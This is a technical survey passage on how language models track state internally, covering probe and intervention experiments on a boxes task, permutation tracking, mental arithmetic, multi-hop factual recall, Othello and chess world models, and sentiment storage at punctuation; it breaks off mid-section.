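REMOVE is harder to study than PUT or a swap because the correct answer leaves an object out. Tang and colleagues suspected that the model attaches a tag to removed objects. To look for this tag, they used their three-way probes (absent, present or removed), one for each pair of object and box, or 700 per layer. They trained one set at the box numbers and another at the object tokens.

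After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probe for the jar and Box 2 should output "removed". In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the object did this almost as well as probes at the box number. Most of the errors at the object came from MOVE. These errors are unavoidable because the model processes "apple" before either box number in "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". Without MOVE, the probes at the object were almost perfect however many phrases came before, while accuracy at the box number declined steadily through the prompt.

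The score at the object is easier to achieve than it looks because it counts only the pair in the current phrase. A probe at "jar" could output "removed" because the phrase begins with "Remove the", without any information about Box 2. These scores alone don't show which of the two tokens the model uses, though the box number might seem the better candidate because it comes after the complete instruction.

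### Erasing the tag

To find out, Tang and colleagues erased the information that the probe relies on and let the model continue. They used null-space projection:

1. Take the weights of the trained probe, one vector w for each of the three classes.
2. Identify the null space, which consists of all directions that the probe ignores. A vector v is in it if w · v = 0 for each of the weight vectors.
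3. Remove the part of the activation x that lies outside the null space.
4. Put the edited vector back at the same token and layer, run the remaining layers and see how the answer changes.

With a single weight vector, step 3 is

x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

Suppose w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1). Then w · x = 10 and w · w = 25, so the edit subtracts 0.4 times w and leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new product is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. The edit makes this product zero for any x, so the probe gives the same output for every prompt. With three weight vectors, the edit removes the part of x in the space they span, which is at most three of the 5,120 dimensions in CodeLlama-13B.

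The edit is small, but it isn't perfectly precise. It removes only what this probe reads, so another copy of the information may survive in a different form or at another token. The same directions may also carry information that the model needs for something else. Tang and colleagues therefore counted an intervention on REMOVE as successful only if the removed object returned to the answer and the other objects in the box stayed. They used 100 prompts for each operation, all of which contained a single operation and which the model answered correctly before the edit.

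Erasing the removal tag at the object in the early layers brought the removed object back, but erasing it at the box number did not. Three stronger interventions at the box number also failed to restore the object: erasing the tag across a whole run of layers, reversing it, and strengthening the signal for "present". Results in Llama-3.1-70B were similar. The probes at the box number therefore find a removal tag that these models don't appear to use.

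The model does use the box number for some operations. In "Put the watch into Box 1", erasing the corresponding information at "1" in a few early layers made the model omit the watch but still name the peach. Doing the same at "watch" often made the model drop the peach as well. In about 80% of these errors, it named an object mentioned just before or after the correct one, as if the edit had disturbed its pointers. A token can thus matter for one operation and not for another, even when the same kind of probe works on both.

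It is still unclear how the removal tag reaches the answer. Tang and colleagues tested whether later tokens read it as a position, like an order ID, by copying the entire REMOVE phrase from a prompt that removes a different object. The copying shifted the removal to the expected position in only about 15% of cases.

### Failures that the removal tag predicts

The vector at "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2" cannot depend on the "2", since that comes later. A tag at "jar" therefore cannot encode which box the phrase names, and a model that relies on the tag may treat the jar as removed from every box. The original boxes task would never reveal this error because each object exists only once, so removing the jar from every box gives the same answer as removing it from Box 2.

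The model's scores already showed a sign of this global removal. When an instruction removed an object from a box other than the queried one, the object still fell relative to other objects in the ranking of possible answers. It fell further when the instruction concerned the queried box, so some information about the box has an effect, but it seems too weak to override the global tag.

Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt in which global removal gives the wrong answer:

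- **Removal from the wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Duplicate objects.** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. After the removal of the pill from Box 0, Box 3 should still contain one.
- **Re-introduced objects.** An instruction removes the peach from Box 1 and the next one puts it in Box 0, which should then contain the peach.

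They tested 300 prompts of each kind. In the table, "dropped" is the share of prompts in which the model wrongly left the object out, and "repaired" is the share of those failures corrected by erasing the tag at the object in the single layer where this worked best. The last column, calculated here, is the share of all prompts in which the object would still be missing after the repair.

| Prompt | Model | Dropped | Repaired | Still missing |
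|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | CodeLlama-13B | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Removal from the wrong box | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Duplicate objects | CodeLlama-13B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Duplicate objects | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Re-introduced objects | CodeLlama-13B | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Re-introduced objects | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 0.50 | below 0.01 |

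The duplicate objects are the best test. An instruction to remove the hat from a box that doesn't contain it is odd, and a reader might assume that the writer meant the hat in Box 3. With two pills, the instruction makes sense as written, so a reader has no reason to reinterpret it. CodeLlama-13B also leaves objects out for other reasons, so some of its failures may have nothing to do with REMOVE. But in both models, erasing the tag repaired nearly three quarters of the failures with duplicates, which is good evidence that the tag caused most of them. The repair rates are probably a little high because they come from the best layer.

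The prediction partly failed for re-introduced objects. If Llama-3.1-70B applied the tag regardless of what came afterwards, it should often omit the peach, but it did so in only about 3 of 300 prompts. With so few failures, the repair rate of 0.50 for that row means almost nothing. A later PUT evidently overrides the tag in this model. In CodeLlama-13B, the failure was common but the repair seldom worked. Tang and colleagues think that this model also has trouble ordering the two operations correctly, which erasing a tag can't fix.

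### Combining probes with interventions

A probe can show what a token holds, but testing whether the model uses it takes an intervention, so it helps to plan the two together. The intervention should target the same token and layer as the probe, and its predicted effect should be specific enough to distinguish it from general damage. "The model will output 'beer'" is a much better prediction than "the answer will change". An edit of the same size in a random direction is a useful control.

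Failed interventions can also mislead, because if a model keeps the same information at two tokens, erasing only one copy may have no effect. The removal tag at the box number doesn't look like such a case, since erasing the other copy was enough to restore the object. In general, though, it is safer to erase both copies before calling one unused.

| Probe result | Intervention result | Example | What one can conclude |
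|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the information | Changes the answer as predicted | Removal tag at the object | The model uses the information at this token, at least in prompts like these. Other copies may matter too. |
| Finds the information | No effect | Removal tag at the box number in a REMOVE phrase | The information is there, but there is no evidence that the model uses this copy. A backup elsewhere could hide its role. |
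| Finds the information | Changes the answer, with side effects | "Present" tag at the object in a PUT phrase | The token matters, but the edit disturbs more than the tag. A narrower edit is needed to establish what the tag does. |
| Does not find the box's contents | Changes the answer as predicted | Box number in a PUT phrase | The token matters for some other reason. The next step is to probe for a pointer or a tag, and to check other layers. |
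| Does not find the information | No effect | None in these experiments | There is no sign that the token matters for this question. Information that is duplicated or spread over several tokens could escape both tests. |

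## Telling step-by-step assembly from assembly all at once

If a model first assembles the contents of Box 1 at the final "the", it might start with the peach, add the watch a few layers later and the apple a few layers after that, or it might fetch all three objects in the same few layers. The finished vector could be identical in both cases, so a probe for the final contents can't distinguish them. To tell which happened, researchers have to look for intermediate results in lower layers or at other tokens.

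### Probes for a box's earlier contents

Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict what the queried box used to contain. In the worked example, two operations affect Box 1, so it has three successive states: the peach, then the peach and the watch, then all three objects. They trained a separate set of local probes for each state at every layer, again at the token "the". If the model applies the operations one after another across layers, accuracy should peak in the lowest layers for the oldest state and in the highest layers for the final state.

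They found no such order in CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B, and concluded that these models process the operations in parallel. They included only prompts the model answered correctly, so wrong answers can't explain the result. However, this filter must leave few CodeLlama prompts with many operations.

The result is hard to interpret because the labels for different states overlap. Of the nine objects in the example, only the watch and the apple differ between the first and last state of Box 1. Probes that perfectly decoded only the final contents would match the labels for the first state on seven objects (78%) and those for the middle state on eight (89%). Their accuracy on the earlier states would then peak in the same layers as their accuracy on the final state, which could hide a faint trace of the earlier states in lower layers. The heights of the curves also aren't comparable, because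 always predicting "absent" scores 89% on the first state and 67% on the last.

Scoring only the objects whose status changed would help distinguish step-by-step assembly from assembly all at once. The most useful are objects that left the box, such as the jar when the query is about Box 2. A model that works through the operations in turn should represent the jar as in the box at some layer and as gone at a higher one. The watch is less informative because a probe can learn that an object from a PUT phrase was not in the box at the start.

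### Four ways to combine a series of swaps

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a task in which the model can't look up the answer. Every token is a permutation, an instruction to rearrange a fixed set of objects, and the model has to output the arrangement after each one. They trained small models, mostly the 12-layer Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects.

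A short example with three objects in a row uses only swaps:

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | peach, watch, apple |
| 1. swap first and second | watch, peach, apple |
| 2. swap second and third | watch, apple, peach |
| 3. swap first and second | apple, watch, peach |
| 4. swap second and third | apple, peach, watch |

Li and colleagues describe four algorithms that a transformer could use. The sequential algorithm works down the table, applying one instruction per layer, so 100 instructions need about 100 layers. The parallel algorithm finds the last row in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. This is possible with three objects because the problem reduces to two kinds of counting, but theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for five.

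The associative algorithm combines neighbouring instructions before applying them. Instructions 1 and 2 together move every object one place to the left, with the first going to the end. Instructions 3 and 4 do the same. The next layer merges the two results into a move of two places to the left, which turns "peach, watch, apple" into "apple, peach, watch". Each layer doubles the number of instructions covered, so four instructions take two layers and 100 take seven.

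The parity-associative algorithm first computes whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which it can do in a few layers however long the sequence is. Here there are four swaps, and an even number can produce only three of the six possible rows. The algorithm then uses associative steps to find the right one.

### How probes and patching tell them apart

Li and colleagues first used probes to distinguish the algorithms. At each layer, one linear probe predicts the current arrangement from the vector at each instruction, and another predicts only the arrangement's parity, which is whether reaching it takes an even or odd number of swaps. After six layers, the sequential algorithm would have computed about 6 of the 100 arrangements, and the associative algorithm about 64.

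The second test, prefix patching, shows how far information has travelled. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean sequence and store its activations.
2. Change the first instruction. In the example, "swap first and third" would make the row end as "peach, watch, apple".
3. Run the changed sequence, but at one layer replace the vectors at the first t tokens with those from the clean run.
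4. Measure how far the output moves back towards the clean answer.

The measure uses D, the log probability of the clean answer minus that of the changed answer:

restoration = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_clean − D_changed)

If D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the changed run and 0 after patching, the patch has restored half of the difference.

Suppose the model uses the associative algorithm. After one layer, the vector at instruction 2 already includes the changed first instruction, so patching only the first token comes too late, but patching the first two tokens restores the answer. After another layer, the change has reached instruction 4 and the patch has to cover all four tokens. In general the algorithms leave these signatures:

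| Algorithm | Arrangements a probe can read | Parity probe | Shortest prefix that restores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | grow by a fixed number per layer | rises with the arrangement probe, or stays flat | one token longer per layer |
| Parallel | all, after a fixed number of layers | perfect after a fixed number of layers | the first token until then, the whole sequence afterwards |
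| Associative | double with each layer | rises with the arrangement probe, or stays flat | doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | double with each layer | perfect in the lower layers | doubles with each layer, but restores only about half on average once parity is settled |

The half in the last row is an average over two kinds of changed sequence. If the change preserves parity, the patch can restore the answer completely. If it flips parity, the later tokens already carry the wrong parity, and so does the patched model's answer.

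With both three and five objects, some of the trained models matched the associative signature and others matched the parity-associative one. Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes matched different signatures. The associative models generally performed better on longer sequences. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithm. Sequence length had already ruled out a purely sequential solution, since a 12-layer model can't process 100 instructions at one instruction per layer.

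The parity probe matters because a model that has computed only parity can appear to have computed part of the arrangement. At about the second layer, probes on parity-associative models gave the correct arrangement of three objects a probability of one third, compared with one sixth for a random guess. The model had ruled out three of the six arrangements without determining any object's position.

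Li and colleagues stress that a model using either algorithm must show that algorithm's signatures, but that showing them doesn't prove the model uses it. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its transformers seem to have learned largely separate solutions to permutation problems of different lengths, so what looks like one algorithm may not be general.

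The boxes result from Tang and colleagues is evidence against sequential updating at "the", but not against the associative algorithm. In that algorithm, the last token first holds the combined effect of instructions 3 and 4, then the final result, while the arrangement after instruction 2 forms at instruction 2. The last token never holds an earlier arrangement, so probing it for one would find nothing, even though the model composes the state in stages. A better test for the associative algorithm would probe for net changes, such as whether the last two operations together brought the apple into the box.

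### Do named objects make the order unnecessary?

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ from those of Li and colleagues because the boxes prompts name the objects that move. "Put the watch into Box 1" contains the word the model will need to output, whereas "Swap first and second" names no object, so the model must work out what was in those places to answer.

This explanation can be made more precise. Each operation in the boxes task names the object and every box involved, and the generator allows only possible operations. An object is therefore in a box exactly when

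(phrases that put it there) − (phrases that take it out) = 1

The count includes the initial description. For the apple, it gives 1 − 1 = 0 in Box 0 and 1 − 0 = 1 in Box 1. The order of the phrases doesn't affect the count, so a model could correctly process them all in parallel. Tang and colleagues call the task fundamentally sequential, but in this version that is true only of the story. The models may not use this exact tally, and the removal tag suggests they use something cruder. Still, they gain little on this task by applying operations in order.

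Operations that move a box's contents without naming them would remove this possibility. Suppose the apple starts in Box 0, and the text moves the contents of Box 0 to Box 1 and then the contents of Box 1 to Box 2. The apple ends in Box 2, but it would end in Box 1 if the two moves came in the opposite order. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) includes a version of the task with such operations. In one of its prompts, a cigarette moves four times after the only sentence that names it. Repeating the probes for earlier states on prompts like these would test the explanation directly.

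Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) provide some behavioural evidence in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They used a task in which three people swap whatever they are holding, and the descriptions of the swaps don't name the items. Without a prompt to reason in writing, Llama-3-70B was always right after one swap, but its accuracy fell to 58% after two and 38% after three, which is close to chance with three options.

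In another of their tasks, people standing in a line change places, so each swap does name what moves. Llama-3-70B still fell to 54% after two swaps, when guessing would score about 50%. Apparently, naming what moves is not enough if the sentence doesn't also say where it goes. GPT-4o scored at least 96% on this task from one swap to ten, so not every model has this difficulty.

*WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks in which the text names everything. Eighteen models were right about 90% of the time when each update directly assigned a colour, place or status, but 31.7% of the time when updates added or subtracted points and the answer was a single total. The latest assignment is enough to answer the first kind of task, while the second requires combining several numbers, in any order. The comparison is imperfect because the answers are of different types and the 16-token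 limit cut off some replies. Asking the models to write out steps, and giving them more room to do so, raised the score on totals to 88.0%.

If names encourage retrieval, models should be more likely to carry a running state when there is no name to retrieve. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested such a case by asking models to count identical items. They replaced the vectors at the last eight to twelve items with vectors from a sequence of another length, then added more items. For example, if the vectors come from a 20-item sequence and five more items follow, a model that carries the count forward should answer 25, however long its own text is.

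gpt-oss-20b did this exactly in 10 of 13 cases, gemma-4-26b in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Putting a model's own vectors back changed nothing. So these models can, at least sometimes, keep a running quantity before any question appears.

Dai and Fan then applied the same edit to the last operation in a history of two object swaps. In gemma-4-26b, the reported locations moved towards those of the other history in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the condition, compared with 13% to 39% when the edit changed nothing. This is some evidence that the model forms a state before the question, which fits poorly with the idea that models assemble everything at the end. Oh and Demberg found a much narrower effect after a swap, but they replaced a single full stop, while Dai and Fan replaced the whole last operation from layer 8 upwards. The baseline is high and the result covers one model,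 so it doesn't overturn the probe results for boxes, but it is a reason not to generalise from one token or one task to all language models.

### Mental arithmetic at the last token

To answer "42 + 20 + 15 =", a model could compute the intermediate result 62 at the second number, store it there, and add 15 later. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested in *All for One* whether Llama-3-8B needs to work in steps like this when it answers with a single token.

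They removed communication between tokens in two ways. One, context-aware mean ablation, replaces a token's vector with its average over many sums that have the same token at that position but different earlier numbers. The average at "20" still identifies the number and its place in a three-number sum, but contains nothing about 42. The average at the equals sign contains nothing about any of the numbers. This stops tokens from exchanging information specific to the input, but preserves the general computation involved in recognising an arithmetic problem.

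Attention-based peeking is a larger-scale form of attention knockout that blocks a token's attention to everything outside a chosen set of tokens. Every token can still attend to itself and to a marker at the start of the text, because models rely heavily on attention to that marker even though it carries no information about the sum.

Mamidanna and colleagues combined the methods in three stages:

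1. For the first 15 of the 32 layers, the averages replace the real vectors, so no token has information about the other numbers.
2. For the next two layers, the last token can read all the others. The others can read only themselves.
3. For the remaining 15 layers, the last token too can read only itself.

With these restrictions, the model still gave the correct answer to 99.5% of the A+B+C problems it had solved without them. It therefore doesn't need to compute A+B at an earlier token. Three attention heads do much of the transfer, each reading mainly one number. The heads for the second and third numbers are in the first of the two transfer layers, and the head for the first number is in the second layer, so the numbers don't arrive from left to right.

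The result doesn't show that the model adds all three numbers at once. After the transfer, the last token has 15 layers in which it could compute 62 and then 77. The answer becomes clearly readable only at about layer 24, so the model could compute 62 before then. Probing for A+B at the last token, in the layers between the transfer and the answer, would be the arithmetic equivalent of the earlier-state probes for boxes. Mamidanna and colleagues show that the model doesn't need to work step by step across tokens, but their method doesn't test whether it does so across layers.

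Sufficiency also doesn't mean that the unrestricted model works this way, since it could have a backup route. A further test reduces this concern. When the researchers blocked only the last token's access to other tokens in the first transfer layer of the otherwise intact model, accuracy dropped sharply on every arithmetic task they tried. Blocking it in the second transfer layer had the same effect on all but two tasks.

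The same restrictions worked much less well in other cases. The last column of the table gives the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct. Pythia needed fewer blocked layers and seven transfer layers.

| Task | Model | Original accuracy (%) | Correct answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | Llama-3-8B | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| A−B+C | Llama-3-8B | 29.6 | 31.2 |
| A−B+C | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.7 | 96.7 |
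| A×B | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| A+B as a word problem | Llama-3-8B | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| A+B in a Python program | Llama-3-8B | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| A+B | Pythia-6.9B | 58.4 | 62.0 |

The low score for A−B+C in Llama-3-8B may mean little, because the model was already bad at this task. GPT-J, another older model, kept only 64.7% of its correct answers to A+B. The failure on the word problem is the most relevant to the boxes task. In that problem, the model reads that John has some cookies and Jane has some more, and must give the total. The sum is easier than A+B+C, but the model also has to understand a situation, and that evidently needs more exchange between tokens. The arithmetic result therefore can't be used to predict how models process stories about boxes.

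An ablation can reduce accuracy even when the model doesn't need the information it blocks. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways to make tokens wait, including feeding their original embeddings into the later layers. All four reduced accuracy to zero on the same sums that the model could still solve under context-aware averaging. This is probably because these methods gave later layers vectors unlike any they normally receive, or removed the general arithmetic context.

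### The conflict with two-step factual recall

Some research on factual questions does find an intermediate result at an earlier token. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to identify John Lennon (the bridge entity) and then Yoko Ono. The researchers copied vectors from these prompts into another prompt designed to make the model describe what each vector represents.

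In Llama-3-8B, the same model as in the arithmetic study, this method recovered the bridge entity at the end of "Imagine" in 46% of correctly answered prompts, first at layer 9 on average. It recovered the final answer at the last token in 74%, first at about layer 13 or 14. For facts, useful information seems to pass between tokens well within the range of layers where the model could do arithmetic without such exchange.

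Biran and colleagues also tested whether the first step sometimes finishes too late for the second. They took a vector from a higher layer and put it back at a lower one, which gave the model more layers to process it. Across models, up to 66% of wrong answers became correct for some choice of layers. That figure is an upper limit because they tried many combinations and counted the best. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) also found substantial evidence for the first step, but only moderate evidence for the second. A model may also retrieve the bridge entity and then fail to use it, as *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work.

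Mamidanna and colleagues acknowledge that their result contradicts the step-by-step picture. A difference between the tasks may explain this. A model can recall a song's performer from its weights in the lower layers, but it has to compute a sum. If adding two numbers takes until about layer 24, a sum at the second number would be ready too late for the last token to read it in the transfer layers. Gathering the raw numbers first would then make better use of limited depth. This is only a possible explanation, and a three-number sum may take longer than a two-number one.

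The step-by-step picture is also less certain for longer chains of facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of method on questions with up to four steps. In Llama-3-8B, the answer to four-step questions became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the question's subject at layer 5.6. They did not find this reversed order for two-step questions.

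Liu and colleagues suggest that lower layers retrieve many related facts at once and higher layers select among them. A probe that reads the answer from an early layer may therefore be detecting something closer to an association than to a finished computation. So in any layer test, including the one for boxes, the model may finish computing something later than the first layer where a probe can read it.

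### Tracking a sequence or noticing its events

A probe can also appear to find a tracked state when the vector contains only a list of past events. An experiment from August 2026 distinguished these two cases by having a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read login sessions without taking part in them. Users could write only after logging in, three failed logins locked the account permanently, and logging out reset the count of failures. The text never stated the account's current state, and the third failure produced the same error message as the first two.

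A linear probe chose among six states: logged in, locked, rule broken, and logged out with zero, one or two failures. It was right 88.6% of the time. Always choosing the most common state would have scored 20%, but a classifier given the text without the model's activations scored 76.9%. Much of the probe's success could therefore have come from detecting which events were in the session.

Order provides a better test. A login followed by a logout leaves the user logged out, while the reverse order leaves the user logged in. When the same collection of events can lead to more than one state, a method that ignores order can do no better than guess the most frequent one, which scores 60.4%. The probe scored 80.8% on these cases, which is good evidence that the activations reflect the order of events. The ordinary boxes task can't offer this test because a tally that ignores order is always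 right there, but prompts that move a box's contents without naming them could.

However, the model did not seem to count to three. When order mattered, the probe was no better than chance at telling two failures from a locked account, with 50.8% accuracy, and no layer did meaningfully better. On a second set of transcripts that began with the rules, accuracy was still only 56%.

Immediately after a second failure, the probe identified the state correctly in 82% of cases, but after five to eight uneventful turns it did so in only 10%, usually choosing "locked" instead. For accounts that really were locked, accuracy rose from 59% to as high as 96% over a similar stretch. The probe may have relied on the number of turns since the last attempt, because locked accounts stay locked and so tend to have gone many turns without one.

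The experiment tested whether the model held a definite but mistaken count by training two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the vector clearly encoded a wrong count, both probes should have made the same mistake. On the cases that the original probe got wrong, the new probes agreed only 34% of the time, even though the original probe had been 79% to 93% confident. Most of these errors therefore probably occurred because the vector held no count that a probe could decode reliably. The same check would be useful for boxes, where a wrong output at an operation phrase could reflect either a mistaken record or no record.

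## Where context collects before any question is asked: entity mentions, punctuation and function words

The boxes experiments suggest that models bring a box's contents together only once a query names the box. Other research has found state gathered at earlier words, before any question is asked. Whether these findings conflict depends mainly on which words each token had access to and how often training rewarded the model for having the state ready.

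### Reading a beaker at its own description

Much of this work goes back to *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, the 2021 study of beakers and a text game. It used BART and T5, which have an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the continuation. The researchers trained each model further on texts from the two settings, then froze the encoder and trained probes on its output.

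The probe has three parts. The first turns a statement, such as "the third beaker holds two units of red", into a vector by averaging the encoder's vectors for its words. The second, the localizer, selects which tokens of the text the probe reads. The third is a linear classifier that uses the statement's vector and the selected tokens' vectors to predict whether the statement is true. Changing only the localizer tests where in the text the model stores the information.

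For the beakers, the localizer selected the opening description of one beaker, and the probe predicted what that beaker held after people's instructions to drain, pour and mix. The probe was about 75% accurate there, but barely beat the 32.4% baseline at another beaker's description. About 30 of the 43 points above baseline could come from the opening description alone, because copying the opening state would be right 62.7% of the time. This also fits the high scores at the colour word, where the description has just given both the amount and the colour. The remaining 12 or 13 points are better evidence of updating, as is the same probe's accuracy of only 64.9% on an untrained network.

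In the text game, a player explores rooms, opens containers and picks things up. The probe judged whether statements such as "the chest is open" were true, false or still unknown. Reading at mentions of the wrong entity lowered BART's score by only 2.4 points, and T5's by even less. Guessing each entity's most common state scored about 82%, which limits how large these differences can be, but most of the probe's gain over that baseline remained at the wrong entity. Information about the game's state was evidently spread widely over the text.

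The choice of mention mattered more. The probe on T5 recovered every fact about the game in 58.6% of cases from the last mention of each entity, compared with 51.5% from the first mention and 53.8% from the average of all mentions. Averaging can therefore lower accuracy by combining a good position with worse ones.

### Why a decoder can't do the same

The researchers also tested whether the models use this information. They wrote two texts that open with the same description, followed by an instruction that empties the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They took the encoder's vectors for the description in the first text and replaced those for the second beaker with the corresponding vectors from the second text. The mixed vectors should represent both beakers as empty, although neither text describes that situation.

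T5's decoder then wrote an instruction that made sense with both beakers empty in 75.4% of cases, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unmixed vectors. For BART, the rate was 57.7% with the mixed vectors and 20.4% and 16.1% with the unmixed ones. The test used computer-generated instructions, but it is good evidence that the state stored at a beaker's description affects what the model writes.

The swap succeeds because the encoders of BART and T5 are bidirectional, so the vectors for "the second beaker" can include information from an instruction to drain it that comes several sentences later. This experiment could not work in a causal decoder, because the two texts share the description and its vectors would be identical in both.

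The 2021 results are therefore compatible with those for the boxes. An entity's first mention can hold its final state in an encoder, but in a decoder the closest equivalent is the latest mention, which for Box 1 is the number in the last phrase that changed it. Tang and colleagues found little there, although they read only the last layer.

Presenting the story twice is a simple way to give a decoder some of an encoder's advantage. The second copy of "the peach is in Box 1" comes after every operation in the first copy, so its vectors can reflect all of them. Repeating the answer options after a reading passage helped decoders for the same reason. If a probe could recover the final contents of Box 1 from the second copy, before any query, the decoder's left-to-right reading would explain much of the difference between the two studies.

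### Models that know the whole board

Some causal decoders do carry a complete state from token to token. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Each token represents the square where a player puts a disc, and the model never sees the board. A move flips every line of opposing discs that it encloses, so the colour of a square can depend on many earlier moves. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

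Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move. A small neural network got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained model. Linear probes always got at least 20% wrong. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, and the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

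The linear probes had failed because of their labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the same kind of model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and that linear probes worked with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". A black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" every move, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights each turn, which it can't do.

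Because the global probes tested for box numbers, they might likewise miss a record of the boxes organised by something else, such as order in the list. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found a record of the current Sudoku board organised by the groups of cells that the rules constrain, rather than by individual cells.

Chess models show similar results on games between people. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes a 16-layer model trained to predict game records one character at a time. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained model. Karvonen then deleted a piece from the model's internal board by subtracting the probe's vector for it. The share of the model's moves that were legal without that piece rose from 40.5% to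 92.0%, although the written record of the game had not changed.

Linear probes can read the chess board better at some characters than at others. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) follows earlier chess work in reading it at the full stop after each move number, as in "2.Nf3", where White is about to move, and notes that linear probes find little of the board at some other characters. Partway through a move, it isn't clear what the correct board would be.

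### Does the next move explain the record?

An Othello model needs the state of the board more often than a language model needs the contents of the boxes. The Othello model has to predict a legal move at every token, which requires the colours of discs across much of the board. A language model can predict most words in ordinary text without knowing what any box contains.

Some evidence fits this explanation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Othello models to output the board. The boards from Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, often contained errors but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. Vafa and colleagues conclude that models often recover "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

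But the immediate next move can't be the whole reason, because Rofin and colleagues found that the information required for later predictions also shapes an Othello model's record. A better explanation is that the model needs the record often throughout the game, rather than at one particular token. This explanation also fits the permutation-trained models, which had to output the arrangement after every instruction.

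The games differ from the boxes in other ways too. The game models are trained from scratch on a single activity, and in Othello every token is a complete event. A fairer test would be to train two small models on the same boxes stories, one with a query after every operation and the other with a single query at the end. If models form a record of the state because they need it often, global probes at the full stops should succeed only in the first model.

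### How far is this a world model?

Researchers disagree about whether a readable board amounts to a world model, an internal version of the rules and state that the model relies on generally. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argue that it does. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including BART and T5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier work on a single architecture.

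Vafa and colleagues tested generalisation instead. They assigned each board a random 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few examples, and compared its answers for different games that had reached the same board. A model that relies on the board should give both games the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one without that training scored 0.71, so learning to play had not made it more likely to treat equivalent positions alike.

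An earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), has a version of this test that needs no further training. It checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two game histories that lead to the same board. The test would transfer easily to the boxes, where two series of operations that leave the same contents should produce the same answers to every query.

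Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested chess models against an adversary that played legal moves as White and tried to make the model reply with an illegal one. One version of the adversary always chose the move after which a probe decoded the board least accurately. If the model based its replies on the board state the probe decoded, this should have been an effective attack.

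An adversary that used the board extracted from the model did worse than random play against all 12 models trained on random games. Against the standard model trained on 10 million such games, it succeeded 54.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for random play and 97.2% for an adversary that used the model's own probabilities for illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the extracted board has no causal role in the next prediction.

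The two studies looked at different layers, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Karvonen's result with deleted pieces. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where the model no longer needs a board for later computation. In Karvonen's larger model, the board was most readable around layer 12 of 16. A last-layer probe can therefore be wrong even if the board the model used a few layers earlier was right. The attacks do show that a model can have near-perfect probe scores and still break the rules when an opponent steers it into unfamiliar positions.

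### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Decoders trained on ordinary text also collect some information early. The best evidence concerns sentiment (whether a phrase is positive or negative). *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative, and traced where models store this information.

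In one of their tasks, the model reads that John hates parties and Mark loves them, then reads about an invitation to a gala, and the prompt ends with "John feels very". The model should prefer "nervous" to "excited". The comma after "John hates parties" comes long before the model can tell whose feelings matter, so anything stored there was stored before the question was asked.

Tigges and colleagues replaced the values that attention copies from these phrases with those from a prompt where the preferences were reversed. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model could not attend to other tokens instead. In Pythia-2.8b, replacing the whole phrase reduced the preference for the right word by 75%. Replacing only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the comma, which has no sentiment of its own, reduced it by 37%.

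The full stop became more important as the researchers inserted irrelevant text between the preference and the question:

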